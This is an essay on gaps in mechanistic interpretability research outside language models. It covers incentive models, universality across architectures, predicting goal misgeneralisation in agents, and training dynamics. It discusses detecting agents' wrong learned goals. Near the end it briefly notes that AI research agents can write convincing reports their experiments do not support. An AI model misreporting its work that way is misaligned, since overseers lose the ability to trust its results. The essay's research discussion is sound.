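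In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, ten researchers each have time for one project. A language-model project is worth 5 points to the person who does it, through citations and job offers, and 1 point to the others combined. Testing a language-model method on an agent is worth 3 points to the person who does it, because fewer people will read the paper. But the first such test is worth 9 points to the others combined, because they learn how far they can trust the method. A second test is worth 2 points to them, and any further tests are worth nothing to them.

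| Researchers who run a test | Value of language projects | Value of tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 54 | 12 | 66 |
| 2 | 48 | 17 | 65 |
| 3 | 42 | 20 | 62 |

The field does best if exactly one person runs a test. But that person would get 3 points instead of 5, so all ten choose language models and the total stays at 60, even though nobody has made a mistake or undervalued the test. The other nine would have a combined gain of 8 points from the test, after subtracting the small benefit they lose from having one fewer language project. They could make up the tester's loss of 2 points and still be better off. In practice, a funder or a prize would have to provide that compensation.

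Some researchers enjoy working on images or games enough to accept a smaller audience, which is one reason such studies still exist. Nanda and Engels's team argues that the field has too much curiosity-driven science because researchers find it so appealing. One commenter on their post disagreed, arguing that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries. Neither was discussing tests of generality in particular, and carefully repeating someone else's method on a new network may be less fun and less prestigious than pursuing a new idea.

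### When concentration is efficient

An important advantage of studying similar models is that researchers can share software, trained autoencoders and known circuits, and can check one another's results. Some also objected to a push into images because they thought interpretability had not yet accomplished anything useful in any domain, and that it made sense to get it working in one first.

Suppose that each language project also gains *k* points from every other language project. With *n* such projects, this adds *k* × *n* × (*n* − 1) points to the total. Ten projects add 90*k* and nine add 72*k*, so moving one researcher to a test now loses 18*k* points. Without this loss, the test was worth 6 points to the field, so it is worthwhile only if *k* is less than one third.

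| Benefit from each other language project (*k*) | Total with no test | Total with one test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 66 |
| 0.2 | 78 | 80.4 |
| 0.5 | 105 | 102 |

Concentrating on language models is best for everyone at *k* = 0.5, but at *k* = 0.2 it is best for each individual and not for the field. All ten researchers choose language models in both situations, so it is impossible to tell from their choice which one they are in.

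Researchers could estimate the missing quantities. For *k*, they could check how often new papers on language models reuse earlier software, autoencoders or circuits, and whether that reuse saves time. They would also need to count papers that duplicate one another's results, which can happen in a crowded field. Each additional researcher may have helped the others a lot when there were only a handful, but may help them little now that there are hundreds. If so, concentrating on language models could have been efficient in 2022 but wasteful by 2026.

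One could measure the value of a test by repeating a sample of well-known language-model findings on an image model and an agent. If nearly all of them held, further tests would be less urgent. If many failed, one could then check whether language-model researchers changed their methods in response. A test that corrects other people's work but earns its author few citations or job offers would fit the first example well.

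A funder could also test the incentives by offering modest grants for such repeats, with trained agents and working software supplied. Many good applications would suggest that researchers had wanted to do this work but couldn't afford to. If few people applied, a lack of interest or a belief that the results wouldn't matter would be more likely explanations than low pay and poor tools.

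## What knowledge was lost, and did it matter?

A missing study matters little if nobody would have acted on its result. Few researchers, for example, would change their plans on learning whether activation patching works on InceptionV1. But some of the other unanswered problems matter to the whole field, because they test how far its findings generalise and whether its explanations can predict anything.

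### Do the findings hold outside transformers?

Nanda wanted to know how much work would be wasted if AI developers abandoned the transformer. Barez and colleagues still list this as an open problem. They report that researchers have adapted steering vectors, knowledge editing and other methods, with varying success, to recurrent language models such as Mamba and RWKV. These models compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can access each earlier token.

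Other designs are harder to study. Researchers often measure an intervention by how much it changes a model's next token, but a diffusion language model fills in several positions at once. In some transformers, a router selects a few of many small networks, called experts, for each token. Patching one layer can change which experts later layers select, making it hard to separate the effect of the patched activation from the effect of the new route.

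Direct comparisons between architectures are fairly encouraging. *Towards Universality* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare Mamba with a transformer and found that most features were quite similar. Both networks also used the same algorithm for induction (continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text), apart from a small "off-by-one" difference. But the paper compared the circuits only qualitatively, and an autoencoder may miss the features that differ.

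In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj (2026) compared two small models over 10 million tokens and placed 99.98% of Mamba's features near the top of a similarity scale. With a result this uniform, it is unclear whether the scale could have revealed a difference. Nagaraj calls the support preliminary.

The evidence on image models is better than the unanswered problems suggest. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers and nine of other designs, all trained to classify the same photographs. The study described each network by 50 dimensions and scored how widely other networks shared them. The scores did not depend on the type of architecture. In a separate comparison of training tasks, networks trained to classify objects scored highest and those trained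 to remove noise scored lowest.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found curve circuits in an ordinary vision transformer, in DINOv2 and in CLIP. As in InceptionV1, the curve detectors combine lines at different angles. The paper shows selected examples, and nobody has rewritten these circuits by hand, but the main idea of the 2020 work evidently wasn't limited to one convolutional network.

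Researchers dispute how far such similarities extend. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed in 2024, increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. One way to test this with two networks is to take a photograph, find the ten others that each network represents most similarly to it, and count how many appear on both lists. Other measures compare how the networks arrange the whole set of photographs.

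Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can score higher on such measures merely because they are larger. They corrected for this by shuffling the data to measure the score expected by chance. After the correction, agreement about near neighbours remained, but most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared.

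Two replies followed within months. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that networks also agree on which distant items are related, but much less on exact distances. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed that the correction itself can remove the overall convergence when it uses the best match among many layers. They consider the question open.

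Interpretability may not need networks to converge on the same internal representations. Barez and colleagues distinguish this from convergence on algorithms alone, for which the evidence is stronger. If two networks detect curves by combining lines, a researcher who understands one knows what to look for in the other, even if their activations differ.

The loss is greatest for agents trained by reward, which these comparisons leave out. An image classifier must distinguish every category it labels, but an agent needs only the information that helps it act. Even two maze-playing agents can differ in a basic way: the mouse had channels for its one target, while the Heist agent had none specific to any of its four. Too few agents have been studied to tell which of them is typical.

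### Can anyone predict an agent's goal before testing it?

Predicting the CoinRun failure from the agent's network (8.7) would have been a useful test of whether interpretability can reveal a failure before anyone sees it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting generalisation failures a significant challenge for current methods.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, showed that such prediction is possible in a simple case. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. In training, two rules always gave the same answer:

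- The string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.
- The brackets are also properly nested, so no bracket closes before it opens.

For instance, "(())" satisfies both rules and "(()" satisfies neither. The string "))((" satisfies only one, because it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but the nesting is wrong. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they followed different rules on strings like "))((".

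The team looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, distinguished the positions where the string so far contained more closing brackets than opening ones. Networks with such a head usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. The researchers could therefore learn something about how a network would handle the new strings before testing it on any of them.

But these heads did not always cause the behaviour. When the team made every head spread its attention evenly, some networks became better at applying the nesting rule. The most common type of head was a sign that a network had learned the rule, but it interfered with applying the rule to new strings. The same edit reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so a test limited to familiar data would have shown almost no effect.

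A warning sign could therefore be enough to answer 8.7, without a full account of the circuit. However, finding a reliable sign requires many networks whose behaviour in the new situation is already known and varies. CoinRun agents mostly fail in the same way, so a researcher would first have to train a more varied collection.

Researchers can also predict an agent's goals without looking inside its network. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. Some agents learned one goal, and others learned two in succession. Brown and Young then tested each agent in new mazes with pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first.

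The choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and an agent often continued to prefer features of its first goal after training on a second.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the goal's value to a fixed level. In an invented example, that level is 4 and the agent learns about shape four times as fast as about colour. It trains first on a red cross, then on a blue cross.

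| Feature | Value after the red cross | Value after the blue cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.16 |
| Cross | 3.2 | 3.84 |

The blue cross is already worth 3.2 when the second stage begins, because the agent values crosses. Only 0.8 remains to be learned, and blue gets a fifth of it. If the agent must now choose between a red ring and a blue ring, the model predicts

*P*(red ring) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(0.8 − 0.16)) ≈ 65%

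although its latest training rewarded only a blue object.

The full model has 57 fitted parameters, compared with 4.8 million in each agent's network. It can also represent cases where training on one feature changes the value of another. Fitted only to agents with one training stage, the model also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the model may not yet capture the effects of order properly. All the agents had the same design and played the same kind of game.

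This is the best argument that losing problem 8.7 didn't matter, since it may take less work to predict an agent's goal from its training history than from its network. But Brown and Young had to specify the relevant features in advance, so their method would not have helped anyone who had overlooked the end wall in CoinRun.

Some philosophers and scientists doubt that examining a network can reveal its goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports an experiment on up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. A classifier given only a network's weights could not identify which task the network had learned. The paper argues that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for it to be detected. Li and colleagues' result suggests that this conclusion is too broad, since activations on familiar inputs can be informative even if raw weights are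 not. The experiment also provides little evidence about agents that pursue a goal over many steps, because its networks only classified points.

Better training might also make prediction less necessary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that maximising average reward, as is usual, permits this kind of failure when training is only approximately successful. Minimising regret (the reward an agent misses) on the worst level rules it out. Methods based on this aim did better in gridworlds, though they did not always find the intended policy. They also depend on the available levels. If no level separates the coin from the wall, an agent that heads for the wall has no regret to reduce.

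### What happens while an agent trains?

An agent's actions determine what it experiences next, so a small early preference could shape everything it learns later. Problem 8.21 in *200 COP in MI* is to follow this process inside the network. Nanda recommended understanding the finished agent first, then repeating the analysis on a saved copy from earlier in training.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, studied how a policy changes during training. Their agent looked for cheese in a gridworld. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the training episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agent went through three phases:

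1. It moved up and left with equal probability.
2. It headed for the top-left region, collecting the cheese on the way if it could.
3. It went directly to the cheese.

Someone who stopped training in the second phase would have an agent much like the misdirected mouse. The team's theory explains why such a policy might come first. For an idealised learner, it compares policies by a quantity that is roughly

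*F* ≈ *nG* + λ ln *n*

Here *n* is the number of episodes experienced, *G* is the policy's regret and λ measures its complexity. A policy has a low λ if many nearby settings of the weights work about equally well. The learner favours the policy with the lowest *F*. Suppose a simple policy has *G* = 0.10 and λ = 5, while a complex one has *G* = 0.02 and λ = 20.

| Episodes | *F* for the simple policy | *F* for the complex policy |
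|---|---|---|
| 500 | 81 | 134 |
| 5,000 | 543 | 270 |

The simple policy wins at first because the complexity term matters most when the agent has little experience. With more episodes, the policy's higher regret outweighs this advantage. In the experiment, regret fell sharply between phases while the estimated complexity rose, as the theory predicts. This agreement is informative because the agent learned by ordinary gradient training rather than by the idealised process, but the experiment used only a simple gridworld. Complexity estimates can show when a policy changes, but they do not identify the circuits responsible.

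In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked why one kind of agent explores well without receiving any reward. The agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how likely they are to lead to the goal. The actor seeks places whose representations resemble the goal's. When the agent visits a place without finding the goal, the critic makes that place's representation less similar to the goal's, so the actor looks elsewhere. Once the agent finds the goal, the representations of places along its route become more similar to the goal's, and the agent starts to repeat that route.

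This partly answers Nanda's question about how the two parts of an agent influence each other during training, although the critic here is not the usual value network. The team reproduced the same behaviour with a simple table of representations instead of a neural network. The explanation lies in the learning rule, so searching for circuits would have been an indirect way to find it. Researchers may therefore be able to learn some of what 8.21 was meant to teach without mechanistic interpretability.

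The two studies show that researchers did not abandon the subject, but neither follows a known mechanism, such as the Sokoban agent's path channels, from its first appearance to its final form. Without such work, it is hard to know whether an agent's early goals disappear, survive unused or still influence it in unfamiliar situations.

Li and colleagues found a hint of the last possibility. Some of their one-layer networks classified new strings by the first bracket alone, a shortcut they did not use on familiar strings. The team suspects that a circuit from early in training survived, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. One of Nanda's "vestigial organs" might therefore become active in an agent in a setting that training never covered.

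### Where can researchers check an explanation?

Barez and colleagues report that the field has no widely accepted benchmarks for its methods. They suggest, among other things, using toy models with known mechanisms, where researchers can check whether a method finds the right answer. Small reinforcement-learning agents and the early layers of image models could supply some of these tests. For example, a researcher could train a sparse autoencoder on the Sokoban network and check whether it recovers the path channels that Taufeeque and colleagues found by inspecting the weights.

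However, even explanations of small networks can be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe three successive accounts of networks trained on group operations, a generalisation of arithmetic. A 2023 paper explained the learned algorithm, a 2024 paper argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a 2025 paper found both incomplete and proposed a framework that covered them. Researchers could find these gaps partly because the networks were small enough for other teams to re-examine. This history is a reason not to treat the Sokoban account, which leaves some channels unexplained, as an answer key.

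Language-model researchers also have their own toy networks. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) uses ten established tasks with documented circuits, including one in which a transformer recognises balanced brackets. The field therefore still had problems with known answers, even though it neglected reinforcement-learning agents.

The neglect left fewer known answers about behaviour that unfolds over time. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that language-model agents pose further challenges. A Sokoban agent is a useful intermediate case because it acts over many steps in a world that a researcher can fully describe. A method that can't recover the Sokoban agent's plan would probably struggle with an agent that browses the web.

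### Reasons to think that little was lost

In July 2024 Nanda wrote that his list was no longer "a reliable source of problems worth working on", though he hoped it would remain useful for historical reasons. Anyone who had spent the previous year on feature visualisation in diffusion models (7.16) would have been using a method that autoencoders were about to replace.

But Nanda criticized the list for omitting sparse autoencoders, which is a reason to change the methods and not necessarily the questions. Methods can also go out of fashion quickly. In 2025, Lewis Smith, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results for sparse autoencoders and made research on them a lower priority. Nanda later told 80,000 Hours, "I have become a big convert to probes", a method older than the list. Throughout these changes, it was still worth asking whether an agent plans or has learned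 the wrong goal.

A more serious objection is that findings from small networks may not transfer to large ones. Li and colleagues found that a quarter of the heads of the most common type behaved differently on new strings, even within the same small network. If a finding can fail after a modest change in the data, there is little reason to trust it in a language model thousands of times larger. This objection is strong against findings about particular circuits, such as the kernels that extend a path in Sokoban, but weaker against tests of methods, because a method that fails where the answer is known gives researchers reason to doubt it elsewhere.

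A few people may also have been enough. Small teams produced the substantial answers on mazes, Sokoban, chess and CLIP, and ten more teams might have added mainly variations. That is plausible for CLIP and diffusion models, which many academic researchers now study. It is less plausible for agents, because the few people working on them produced only a few examples, and we can't learn how other agents plan from understanding one planner well.

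The loss of knowledge about image models seems modest. Later work has shown that simple visual features recur across architectures, and much of the remaining work would fill in details. The loss for agents is larger, particularly for prediction, because the available alternative requires a list of possible goals and researchers rarely know a language model's true goal.

### Could AI research agents close the gap?

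Much of the remaining work is training small networks, saving copies and running standard tests, which AI agents can increasingly do. The best evidence is Du and Chung's experiment, in which AI agents recovered most of a Sokoban paper's findings, though the agents started with a well-chosen question and a trained network.

*The Story is Not the Science* also gives AI agents open questions that nobody has specifically studied, and the agents must devise their own hypotheses and methods. The evaluation includes running the agents' code and using checklists to assess whether the work is coherent, reproducible and general. These checks matter because an AI agent can write a convincing report that its experiment doesn't support.

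Neither study shows that AI agents have solved any of the open problems on Nanda's list. But the problems about small reinforcement-learning agents suit AI agents unusually well, because the experiments are easy to repeat and a person can check many of the claims by changing a maze. People would probably spend more time choosing worthwhile questions and judging unexpected explanations than running the experiments.

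Goal prediction would be a good place to start. Brown and Young have released their code and data, so an AI agent could retrain their maze agents, record activations only in the kind of maze each one trained on, and then predict which objects they prefer in new mazes. Some maze agents would be held back for the final test. The 57-parameter model is the baseline to beat. To make the test closer to CoinRun, the experimenters could add a feature that always accompanies the goal in training, without telling whoever makes the predictions.
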